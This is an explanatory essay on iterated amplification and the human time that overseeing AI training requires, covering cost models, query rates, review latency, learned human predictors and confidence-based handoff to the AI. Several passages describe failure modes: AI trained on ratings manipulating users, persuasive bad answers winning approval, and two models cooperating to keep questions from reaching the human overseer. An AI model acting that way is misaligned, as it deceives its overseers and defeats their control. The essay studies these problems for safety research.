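# Iterated amplification when human time is scarce

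## The training loop and the human's place in it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised it and was at OpenAI when the first experiments came out in 2018. In each round, a person answers questions with help from several copies of the current AI, and the next version learns from the answers they produce together. The person and the AI copies together are the overseer, the term for whoever or whatever supplies the judgments an AI learns from.

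A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing, in order to improve. For some tasks a program can provide the signal, for example by counting up the score in a game of Go. For others a person has to provide it, by labelling images or rating what the system did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough of what the system saw to judge whether it did them well. Iterated amplification is meant to provide a training signal for such tasks.

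Waiting for results doesn't help much. In a choice between two designs for a public transit system, for example, evidence on how a design turned out takes ten years to arrive. The usual alternative is a proxy reward, an easy-to-obtain score that roughly tracks what people care about, such as user satisfaction ratings. But an AI trained heavily on ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly, at which point the ratings are no longer a good measure of what people care about.

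In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's proposal, Cotra (2018) describes a trade-off between broad and narrow training methods. Broad methods reward the AI for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions. They can find strategies that no person would have thought of, and for the same reason a slightly wrong objective could end in disaster. Narrow methods, such as copying an expert's actions, keep the AI close to known human behavior, which is safer but limits the AI to roughly what the expert can do. Christiano proposes keeping the narrow methods and improving the expert.

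The expert improves by dividing up the work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person who could not run the whole defense could still split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. They could also tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that a person can both split a task sensibly and do very small pieces of it.

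### Two rounds of the loop

Cotra writes the procedure as a short program, in which H is the person and A is the AI:

```
A ← random initialization
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

Amplify, the inner step, combines H with many calls to A, so that together they do better than A alone. Distill then trains a fast AI to reproduce what that slow combination does. At the start, A is random and its help is worthless, so H ignores it and works alone. The first round is therefore equivalent to Distill(H), as readers worked out in the comments under Cotra's post.

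Cotra's running example is a personal assistant. In the first round, H does the assistant's work, such as writing emails and scheduling meetings, and A[0] learns to do it as H would. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and many copies can run at once. In the second round, H has one copy find a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another handle the lunch order and another work on the client's budget, then combines the results. H quickly gets answers about as good as H would have reached alone with more time, and uses them to make better decisions than an unaided person could. This arrangement is slow and expensive to run, so A[1] learns to reproduce its decisions directly. A[1] then replaces A[0] as the helper, and Amplify(H, A[1]) oversees the training of A[2].

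H is the same person throughout. The example is easy to misread as having the AI replace H after the first round, and one reader proposed rewriting the pseudocode that way. Another replied that only the helper changes. This matters a good deal for human time because the loop, as written, includes a person in every round, however good the AI has become.

Cotra assumes that A[0] has nearly human-level ability after the first round, which is more than the method needs. Christiano and colleagues describe starting with less. The person can answer some easy questions without help, and the AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and the AI learns those answers too. At each point the person with helpers does modestly better than the AI alone, and the AI learns to match this performance as it keeps improving. Even if the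 teamwork is so inefficient that ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the AI can still learn from them.

All this depends on conditions that Cotra lists as necessary but probably not sufficient. Distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment, meaning roughly that the AI keeps acting as the person would want. At least some people must also be able to keep getting more out of better helpers without reaching a ceiling.

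### Why Go needs no person

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trains in a similar loop but without a human. It started with no knowledge of Go strategy and took three days to find advanced strategies that human players had never found, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). The scarcity of human input was part of the motivation. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

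*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) draws a parallel between AlphaGo Zero's training and iterated amplification. The program learns a function p that suggests moves and a function v that predicts which player will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses p and v to explore possible continuations of the game and usually finds a better move than p would have picked. The search is the amplification, and training p to predict the result of the search is the distillation. A better p makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats until searching no longer changes p's probabilities in a way that p could learn.

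The Go program can do without a person partly because tree search is a fixed algorithm, which its designers had to write only once. It can also do so because every game ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, so v always has a true result to learn from. The transit designs have no such result, or at least not for ten years. In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues put it, the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". When a person splits the transit question into usefulness, cost and risk, and then decides how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth, those choices are the AI's only definition of a good answer.

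This makes the human version shakier. In the discussion under the 2017 post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) raises a different difficulty with the method, which is commonly abbreviated IDA. People tend to measure a Go program only by how well it plays, so they don't separate its capability from its alignment, but a personal assistant can be capable without being aligned. Christiano grants in his post that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, and he hopes for amplification that is more like thinking for longer. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that this kind of loop can produce large gains in capability, but weak evidence about whether the resulting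 system would still serve the person who started it.

### The ideal: people consulting people

If the loop ran forever and every distillation were perfect, the AI would answer each question exactly as H would if H could consult that same AI. Christiano named this imaginary structure HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of humans who consult each other to answer questions, and notes that reaching it would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

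HCH is useful for asking what the method could achieve at best. On Hubinger's analysis, an AI that imitates a tree of people will fall short of what people want from advanced AI if hard problems require intuitive insight that such trees can't reproduce. It should meet that standard if a suitably trained person can always break a hard task into easier ones.

In a comment on Cotra's post, one reader calculates how fast the tree grows if the AI starts out as no help at all and H gets two helpers in each round. After n rounds, the AI is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is one person after the first round, three after the second, seven after the third and 1,023 after the tenth. Only the person at the top is real, and the rest are learned imitations.

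How long the overseer spends on each question depends on the kind of overseer. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two kinds in Christiano's writing. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on each input and reads as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small finite set. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs, enough for about ten words of English, would probably be safe, but that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not.

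The overseer sees only short messages for security, because a longer one might contain a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts the overseer, and the corruption could then spread from copy to copy. The restriction also affects how much human time is needed. If the set of possible inputs is finite, a person could in principle answer each one once and store the answers in a lookup table, though 10⁸ answers at one a minute would take about 190 years nonstop. The drawback of short messages is that the overseer can't use the tacit knowledge that people bring to a task when they see the whole of it. Saunders became more nervous about the approach because Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work, while most people find the high-bandwidth version more intuitive.

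### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

In the Distill step, the AI can learn from the overseer by imitation or by reward. With imitation, the AI trains to predict the answer that H and the helpers would give. The 2018 experiments used imitation, with a hand-written program in place of H. With reward, the AI proposes an answer, the overseer scores it, and the AI trains to get high scores. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need reward-based training, with a reward function learned from the amplified overseer.

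Hubinger compares training the AI on scores with training it on examples. Evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one, so scores may teach the AI more efficiently. Scoring also lets the AI offer ideas that no person would have come up with but that a person can recognize as good. However, it trains the AI to win approval, and a convincing bad idea can win approval too. Developers will notice bad ideas whose flaws show quickly, but if the flaws take years to appear, the method will look better than it is.

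An AI that learns from approval generally approaches a tree of alternating people and models rather than HCH. Each model tries to win the approval of the person below it, who in turn consults an older model. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned. HCH might be the limit again if the person scored each answer by how far it was from what they would have said before seeing it. But then the person would presumably have to work out an answer as well as judge one, which would lose much of the time saved.

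The two approaches also use a person's time differently. A score applies to a particular answer from a particular version of the AI, so the person has to keep scoring as the AI changes and gives different answers. A worked example from a person stays useful for longer, though amplification reduces this advantage because H's decisions depend partly on what the helpers said, and the helpers change from round to round.

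### Who does the judging

In every case so far, oversight has been human-based, meaning that a person judges an answer, or divides a question and combines the results. In learning-based oversight, a model trained on people's judgments does this work. Reward modeling, the research direction that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) sets out, is a clear example. Users give feedback, a model learns a reward function from it, and the AI trains against that model.

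Hubinger points out that amplification doesn't need a person every time. The AI can play the part of H on a fixed fraction of occasions, or more often when it is confident. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model to predict H's decisions, and in ALBA, another of Christiano's proposals, earlier AI systems help to oversee later ones. In all of these, the person's judgment still enters as training data, and any difference between the person's judgment and the model's affects everything the AI learns afterwards.

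The reason to accept that risk is that H's hours do not grow. A is useful to H because it is fast and many copies of it can run at once, but this also means it can produce far more work than H can look at. As A becomes cheaper to run, more answers are available for training, but H can consider only as many in a working week as before, so H sees a shrinking share of them. In a 2016 grant summary, which Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano had already raised the general problem that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable.

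Christiano and colleagues expected that a very sophisticated A could take over even finding useful subquestions. That would reduce H's work, but it would also let A do part of the step that defines its goal.

Once trained, the AI is an ordinary learned model. In the summary, Cotra thought it reasonable to expect that running it would take about as many resources as running a conventional one, but called the time and resources needed for training "a more open question". Cotra had not explored what would have to be true for the process to be practical or to compete with other AI projects.

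## How much human time the loop needs

Suppose a hard question splits into ten subquestions, each of those splits into ten more, and so on for six levels below the original question. The tree would have 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. If people did all the work at 15 minutes per node, the low end of the range for a high-bandwidth overseer, a single answer would take about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work for one person. Automating nine in every ten nodes would still leave nearly 28,000 hours, and adding one more level of questions would bring the total back to about 278,000.

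Distillation reduces the human time needed, because people only do one level of the tree at a time. Splitting a question and combining the ten answers takes one 15-minute session, however many levels the full tree would have, because the AI learned to do the work of the lower levels in earlier rounds.

Training still needs many such sessions. In the 2018 experiments, the AI learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked answers. A program did the splitting in these experiments, but if people had provided 50,000 examples at 15 minutes each, they would have spent 12,500 hours, or three months' work for 25 people. That is less than a twentieth of the time the full tree needs for one answer, and the trained AI can then answer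 any number of similar questions.

Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples than this, because predicting how a person splits a messy question might require a high-quality language model. They still expected splitting to be much easier to learn than solving, since splitting a task is strictly less work for a person than solving it alone. Their method also used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, but this is machine time, which keeps getting cheaper.

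### How many judgments a budget buys

In 2016 Christiano gave a rule of thumb for the affordable query rate, ε, which is the share of episodes (single attempts at a task) on which the training process consults a person. It is roughly the cost of running the learner for one episode divided by the cost of one judgment:

```
ε ≈ (cost of one episode) / (cost of one judgment)
```

At the affordable rate of human judgments per episode, the developer spends as much on human judgments as on running the AI. If an episode costs $0.01 and a judgment costs $20 (15 minutes at $80 an hour), that rate is 1 in 2,000. With $1 million for each, the developer can run 100 million episodes and buy 50,000 judgments.

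The two bills don't have to be equal. Competition from developers who use cheaper training signals limits how much a developer can spend on human judgments. Christiano, in *AI control on the cheap*, suspects that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than the alternative, or maybe even twice as much. Equal bills would double the cost. If the developer can spend only 10% extra, the rate drops to 1 in 20,000, and the $1 million training run gets 5,000 judgments.

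A judgment can also cost much more than $20. Christiano's post describes an overseer who spends several hours evaluating a decision that the AI made in a minute, with hundreds of queries to AI assistants along the way. Two hours at the same wage cost $160, and 300 queries at a cent each add only $3, so almost all of the cost is the overseer's time. At $163 per judgment, the affordable rate is about 1 in 16,000.

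Now suppose that episodes become ten times cheaper while judgments still cost $20. The rate falls tenfold, but the amount of human work depends on what the developer does with the savings:

| Case | Episodes | Spending on AI | Judgments | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 per episode | 100 million | $1 million | 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $0.001 per episode, same spending on AI | 1 billion | $1 million | 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
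| $0.001 per episode, same number of episodes | 100 million | $100,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

If the developer keeps spending $1 million on the AI, people do as much work as before but judge a share of episodes one-tenth as large. If it instead keeps the number of episodes fixed, the rule cuts human work by 90%. The developer could keep judging 1 episode in 2,000, but the judgments would cost ten times as much as running the AI.

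The calculation assumes that human judgment stays expensive while computing gets cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the same assumption in the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the model, but it doesn't show how quickly the gap between the two costs will widen for longer tasks.

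The rule also covers only what a developer can afford, and training may need more or less than that. Christiano aims for "additive overhead", an extra cost that does not grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the AI. He argues that the AI can learn how to do a task from other, cheaper data, and needs human judgments only to learn what people want beyond that. If 50,000 judgments are enough to teach it, they are enough whether the AI runs for 100 million episodes or a billion, so the query rate can fall without harm. They would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

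Christiano grants that this is "certainly not obvious". An AI with a good model of the world could often predict a person's judgment without receiving it, so it needs very little human data for the information alone. In his account, the need to handle adversarial errors sets the minimum for how often people must check. Whether additive overhead is achievable therefore depends on how rare and serious the remaining errors are.

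Some evidence suggests that training can work with fewer judgments than developers have been using. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind method for training language models on people's choices between answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched an older one that used 200,000. In the example above, a tenfold saving would have the same effect on the budget as cutting the price of a judgment from $20 to $2. The paper's projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is much less certain. Matching an older method is also weak evidence that the saving would carry over to tasks where people can't judge an answer without help.

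Choosing which tasks get more labels brings a smaller gain. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of human labels among tasks on which an AI's predictions are more or less reliable. Giving more labels to the tasks where they helped most achieved the same accuracy as an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another.

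Outside training, people may have to review a far larger share of an AI's work. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates AI agents together with the people who oversee them. Two of the systems it tested differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Under Christiano's rule, a developer could afford to judge 30% of episodes only if each episode cost about $6 to run. The comparison is loose because reviewing finished work corrects only that work, while a judgment in training can change how the AI handles thousands of similar cases. But it suggests that additive overhead will be hard to achieve wherever people have to catch individual mistakes.

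### Better judgments or more of them

A developer can spend more human time on a careful judgment or less on a quick one. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this trade-off matters more than researchers tend to assume. Scalable oversight is the problem of assessing an AI's actions even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. Shlegeris focuses on an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand with enough investigation, but they don't have time to investigate them all. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the common example of an AI whose actions no one could ever understand. A better oversight method then gets higher-quality assessments from the same amount of human time.

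As early as 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered training in which people evaluate only a small fraction of a system's decisions. It also suggested that people could provide information about the decisions in aggregate, or noisy hints about the correct evaluations.

Shlegeris proposes considering the per-action oversight budget, the human labor available for each action, which determines how subtle a problem overseers can detect. In the example above, spreading 12,500 hours evenly over 100 million episodes gives 0.45 seconds each, which is useless. The developer has to concentrate the time, for example by spending 15 minutes on 1 episode in 2,000 or two hours on 1 in 16,000.

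The discussion under the post uses the example of an AI that changes software to fix a bug. A reviewer has to rate the change and make sure it doesn't introduce a security vulnerability. That may mean understanding parts of the existing code, the tests the AI added and what the change was for. The reviewer only needs to know how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be. Fifteen minutes might be enough to see whether the fix works, but finding a well-hidden vulnerability could take days.

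The best way to divide the hours depends on how much the AI learns from each judgment. If larger models learn more from each one, developers training them may do best to collect far fewer judgments than they do today and spend far more time on each. Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this possibility and calls for research on how the trade-off changes as models grow.

Shlegeris accepts that money can't solve every case, because some actions could be so subtle that overseeing one would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a project could spend its entire budget on understanding one dangerous action from such a model and still fail. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, take a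 similar view of AI companies' own research. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

I find no reason to doubt the arithmetic of this argument, but it assumes that more time produces better judgments.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. Another hour of the same checks would not necessarily have improved the result.

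### Throughput and latency

Even if a process produces good enough judgments, the budget may not buy enough of them in a given period (throughput is too low), or each may arrive too late (latency is too high). Shlegeris gives two reasons why latency matters. An AI agent may have to wait while someone reviews a potentially catastrophic action, and training that continually updates the AI works less well on delayed judgments.

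Hiring more reviewers raises throughput. If each reviewer makes four judgments an hour for eight hours a day, 25 reviewers make 800 judgments a day and 50 make 1,600. Asking the same 25 people to make more judgments is a poor substitute. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each case, and finds that sending them more cases can make the outcome less safe, because routine cases leave them with less attention for dangerous ones. The paper applied a model of fatigue to scored data and did not involve human reviewers.

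Hiring helps much less with latency, because a two-hour judgment takes two hours no matter how many other people are working. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same point about technological progress in general. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join, because they first have to identify and implement improvements.

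Waiting for people also limits how much time faster computers can save. Suppose a round of iterated amplification takes 1 hour of computing and 24 hours of waiting for people, 25 hours in all. Ten times faster computing would cut the round to 24.1 hours, a reduction of 3.6%, and even infinitely fast computing would save only 4%. Halving the wait for people would cut the round to 13 hours, a reduction of 48%.

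How much this matters depends on the number of rounds. The six-level tree needs seven rounds, one for each level including the top, which would take about a week at 25 hours each. But Christiano and colleagues trained their version continuously, with the AI and the decisions it learned from changing together throughout. Dividing such a process into a thousand small rounds of 25 hours each would make it take almost three years.

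The obvious remedy is to keep training while waiting for the judgments. The AI then learns from judgments of answers that an older version of it gave. Language model developers face a similar problem when one set of computers generates answers while another updates the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They generated the answers with a copy of the model that they refreshed only once every S updates. The largest learning rate (roughly, the size of each update) that avoided a sudden collapse in performance fell approximately in proportion to 1/S.

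If waiting for people had the same effect, faster computing would barely help. Ten times as many updates would fit into each day's wait, but each could be only a tenth as large, so the AI would learn no more each day.

Better training methods can reduce this limit. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), standard GRPO scored 39.0% on a set of benchmarks when the copy was refreshed only every 128 updates. A method designed for old data scored 46.4% with the same delay, about the same as it did with a delay of 8. *GAC* (2026) reports a similar recovery on a larger model, which scored 53.7% with a delay of 16 updates and 53.8% when trained on fresh answers.

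These delays are short by human standards. At one update a minute, a delay of 128 updates lasts just over two hours, while waiting a day for people would mean a delay of 1,440 updates. Song and colleagues and the Gibbs-Gap experiments also used answers that a program could check, so neither tested late human judgments directly.

### When the volume keeps growing

The calculations so far cover a single training run. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models what happens to reviewers over several years as AI output grows. The load on them is the volume of work, V, multiplied by the time that each item takes to review, L. Reviewers can keep up only while this load stays within their capacity, C:

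```
V × L ≤ C
```

If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. A one-off improvement only postpones that point. If capacity is constant and the load grows at a yearly rate g, dividing the load by k postpones it by ln(k) / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, the delay is 2.6 years if the load is halved and 11.4 years if it is cut by 95%.

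A tenfold cut offsets 3.3 doublings in volume, since 2^3.3 is about 10. Those doublings take three years and four months if the volume doubles every year, or 20 months if it doubles every six months. By the same calculation, the 22.7% saving that Ye found would offset about a third of a doubling.

The mathematics is sound, but Naito built the model for patent offices, courts and academic peer review, where anyone can submit work and a person has to review each submission. The model has not been calibrated against data from any of them. In AI training, the developer decides how many episodes to run and doesn't have to judge them all, so the load on people is ε × V × L. If the query rate ε stays at 1 in 2,000, the load grows with V and Naito's conclusion applies. If people judge a fixed 50,000 episodes regardless of V, ε falls as fast as V rises and the load stays constant. But the number of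 unchecked episodes then keeps growing, and the loop depends on Christiano's claim that a fixed number of judgments is enough.

The load also stays constant if L, the time per judgment, keeps falling. Naito's result rules out a single cut as a lasting solution, but iterated amplification is meant to cut L again in every round, because the person gets better helpers each time. To offset 30% annual growth in volume, L would have to fall by 23% a year, and to offset an annual doubling it would have to halve each year.

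Reviewers can reduce L by being less careful, which would look like progress in a count of judgments. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Real gains from better helpers also run out eventually if a person still has to read anything. After eight halvings, a 15-minute judgment takes 3.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the question. If the number of episodes is still growing by then, either people judge a smaller share of them or something else has to judge them, such as the earlier AI systems that act as overseers in ALBA.

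## Training a model to predict the human's steps

A model of the person could take over much of the person's work. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a human predictor, H', to predict which subquestions the person, H, would ask and what H would conclude from the answers.

Their paper calls the AI X, because A stands for an answer. Amplify(H, X) is the person working with copies of X, and Amplify(H', X) is the human predictor working with them. The method has no separate rounds. Instead, four processes run in parallel throughout training:

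1. H answers some questions with help from X. For each question Q, H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and H looks at the answer before choosing the next subquestion. After a set number of subquestions, k, H gives a final answer, A.
2. H' trains on records of these sessions to predict each of H's decisions.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, so that it learns to give A as soon as it sees Q.

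The record of a session is a transcript, τ:

```
τ = (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A)
```

H supplies the subquestions Q1 to Qk and the final answer A, and X supplies the subanswers A1 to Ak. H' learns to predict only the entries that come from H.

X learns from H' because it needs far more examples than a person could give. Each training run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts. A context is the material the questions are about, such as one network. By the end, each context came with 64 or 128 questions. X trained on each question-answer pair about ten times, so a long run could use up to 128 million different pairs. H' can produce that many after training on only thousands of H's decisions because splitting a question is much easier to learn than solving it.

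### One question worked by hand

One of the tasks uses permutations. A permutation, σ, sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, and never sends two numbers to the same place. Here is one for the numbers 1 to 8, in which each arrow shows where σ sends a number:

```
1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 3 → 7 → 5 → 1
```

The 13th power, σ¹³, applies σ 13 times. To find σ¹³(1), H uses the fact that 13 = 6 + 6 + 1. Two calls to X for the 6th power cover 12 of the steps, and one lookup covers the last:

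| Entry | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Training questions | What is σ¹³(1)? |
| Q1 | H | What is σ⁶(1)? |
| A1 | X | 7 |
| Q2 | H | What is σ⁶(7)? |
| A2 | X | 8 |
| Q3 | H | What is σ(8)? |
| A3 | Lookup | 3 |
| A | H | 3 |

Following 13 arrows from 1 gives the same answer. H never has to work out a 6th power, because X learned to do that from earlier sessions. Those sessions split a 6th power into two 3rd powers, each of which takes only three lookups.

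X has to learn the low powers first because H can't correct its mistakes. If X had wrongly answered 2 for σ⁶(1), H would have asked for σ⁶(2), received 4, looked up σ(4) and answered 6. That answer would have been wrong even though every step after the first was correct.

Once X has trained on enough pairs such as "σ¹³(1)" and "3", it answers without splitting the question, and it may use a different method internally. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

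### What the 2018 experiments found

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an AI that trained on the correct answers. The number of calls to H varied by a factor of four between tasks:

| Task | Typical question | Calls to H | Hours at one minute per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after many steps? | 7,000 | 117 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | 6,000 | 100 |
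| Wildcard search | What do the values that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 | 167 |
| Union find | What is the label of the tree that a point belongs to? | 20,000 | 333 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 | 400 |

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled answers. If a person spent one minute on each, every ten million would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work.

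The comparison is less favorable if each call to H covers a whole transcript. H' and X each ran between 3 and 10 times per question, so at a minute per decision the shortest-path task might take up to 4,000 hours. Labelling ten million answers would still take more than 40 times as long.

The computation per question also doubled because of these repeated runs. Producing an answer took 3 to 10 runs of each model, and X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the examples took about as much computation as training on them. A second machine produced the examples while X trained, so the total time stayed the same.

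A hand-coded algorithm played H, so the hours in the table are converted figures rather than measured human time. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it. They also chose tasks whose answers a program could check, which made progress easy to measure, and trained X by imitation rather than reward. They had a ready-made set of training questions, but for a real task the designer would have to make sure that the questions covered every kind of subquestion that might come up.

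The hand-coded H probably has the largest effect on how much human time is needed. For permutations, H' has to learn little more than one rule for even powers and another for odd ones, and the algorithm always applies them the same way. A person comparing two transit systems has no such rule and might split the same question differently on another day. I think 7,000 calls is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for real work.

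### Why the predictor goes out of date

H' learns from transcripts that contain X's answers, and those answers change as X improves. Suppose H asks X how much a transit design would cost. Early in training, X replies with nonsense, so H ignores it and makes a rough guess. Later, X gives a detailed estimate, and H relies on it. If H' had trained only on the early transcripts, it would have kept ignoring X after X became useful. Christiano and colleagues therefore updated H' throughout training.

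The amount of human data needed therefore depends on how much X changes as well as on how many examples H' needs at any one time. If X changes quickly, people also have to supply the data quickly. The 400 hours for the shortest-path task would keep five people busy for ten eight-hour days. If faster computers cut the training time to one day, supplying the same data in that time would take 50 people.

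Collecting a huge number of examples in advance would not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies reward models that learn from people's choices between an AI's answers. Like H', a reward model has to predict human judgments of an AI that keeps changing. If it can't represent those judgments perfectly, the version that best predicts judgments of the AI's old answers is generally not the one that best predicts judgments of its new answers, even with unlimited data on the old ones.

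Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old data, giving extra weight to comparisons between answers that the current AI would be likely to produce. If both answers in a comparison are ten times as likely as they were when people judged them, that comparison counts 100 times as much. The method beat standard training on summarization and chatbot tasks without new labels. But it helps little with kinds of answers that the earlier AI almost never gave, because there are hardly any old judgments of them to reweight.

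Judges can go out of date quickly when an AI trains to get high scores from them. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained an image generator on scores from a fixed judge. As the generator changed, the correlation between the judge's scores and those of an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. They also updated the judge on its own labels every 2,000 training steps. Each update helped for a while, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

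Getting scores from the outside panel for one image in 16 did work, and it produced better results than using an outside judge for every image. The panel consisted of three scoring models, not people, and an AI that imitates H' is under less pressure to exploit the mistakes of H' than one that trains for high scores. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to keep H' up to date by training it on its own predictions.

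A judge's scores don't always become less accurate as a model trains on them. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small language model trained for 100 steps on scores from a judge with well-calibrated confidence. The researchers checked 25,600 answers against a key, and the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no benefit from refreshing training labels after about 250 steps, because the model's answers had barely changed. The refreshes made training take 25% to 60% longer.

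It would make sense, then, to update H' according to how much X's answers have changed. In iterated amplification, those answers have to go from random replies to ones that no unaided person could give.

### When the AI takes the person's place

Hubinger's variant doesn't need a separate H', because the AI itself stands in for H, either for a fixed share of the decisions or whenever it is confident.

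Suppose the model is confident about 90% of decisions and gets 1% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 10% and gets 30% of those wrong. If a person who makes no mistakes takes over a random tenth of all decisions, 3.5% of decisions will still be wrong. If the person instead takes the tenth that the model is unsure about, only 0.9% will be wrong, for the same amount of human work. But if the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, choosing cases by confidence is no better than choosing at random.

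Hubinger had described a more elaborate version in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict how good the first model's answers will be. When a question splits into two subquestions, the procedure examines the one with the lower predicted answer quality and accepts the first model's answer to the other. The first model replaces the person wherever the predicted quality passes a threshold. In the comments, Rohin Shah suggested deciding separately for each subquestion, so the procedure could examine both, one or neither.

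The adversary would also make it easier to find mistakes afterwards. The full tree of subquestions behind an answer may be too large to read, but the adversary can point to the branches most likely to be wrong.

Hubinger cautioned that many unsolved problems would prevent the proposal from producing an aligned AI. Either model might become much stronger than the other. If both developed goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching the person. Even without cooperation, a dangerous behavior might appear only on an input that the adversary had no practical way to find.

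Models are also often confident when they are wrong. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a rule that used GPT-4's confidence, without adjusting it, to decide when to accept its judgments. The rule aimed for 85% agreement with people, but on two of four datasets it missed that target in all 1,000 trials. A separate model trained to estimate confidence did much better. It relied on a calibration set of 500 examples, which would take a person just over eight hours to judge at a minute each. In iterated amplification, someone might have to repeat that work as X changed.

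*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a similar arrangement in which a cheap AI judge passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. Every AI judge tested was confident but performed close to chance on prose with no reference answer. A confidence threshold would then accept many of the wrong decisions without review, and a developer would have to check a random sample of the confident decisions to discover this.

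*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found in simulations that confidence became a less reliable guide to human agreement as the number of candidate answers grew. The effect could be severe for H', which has to choose from all the subquestions a person might ask.

### How well models predict human judgments

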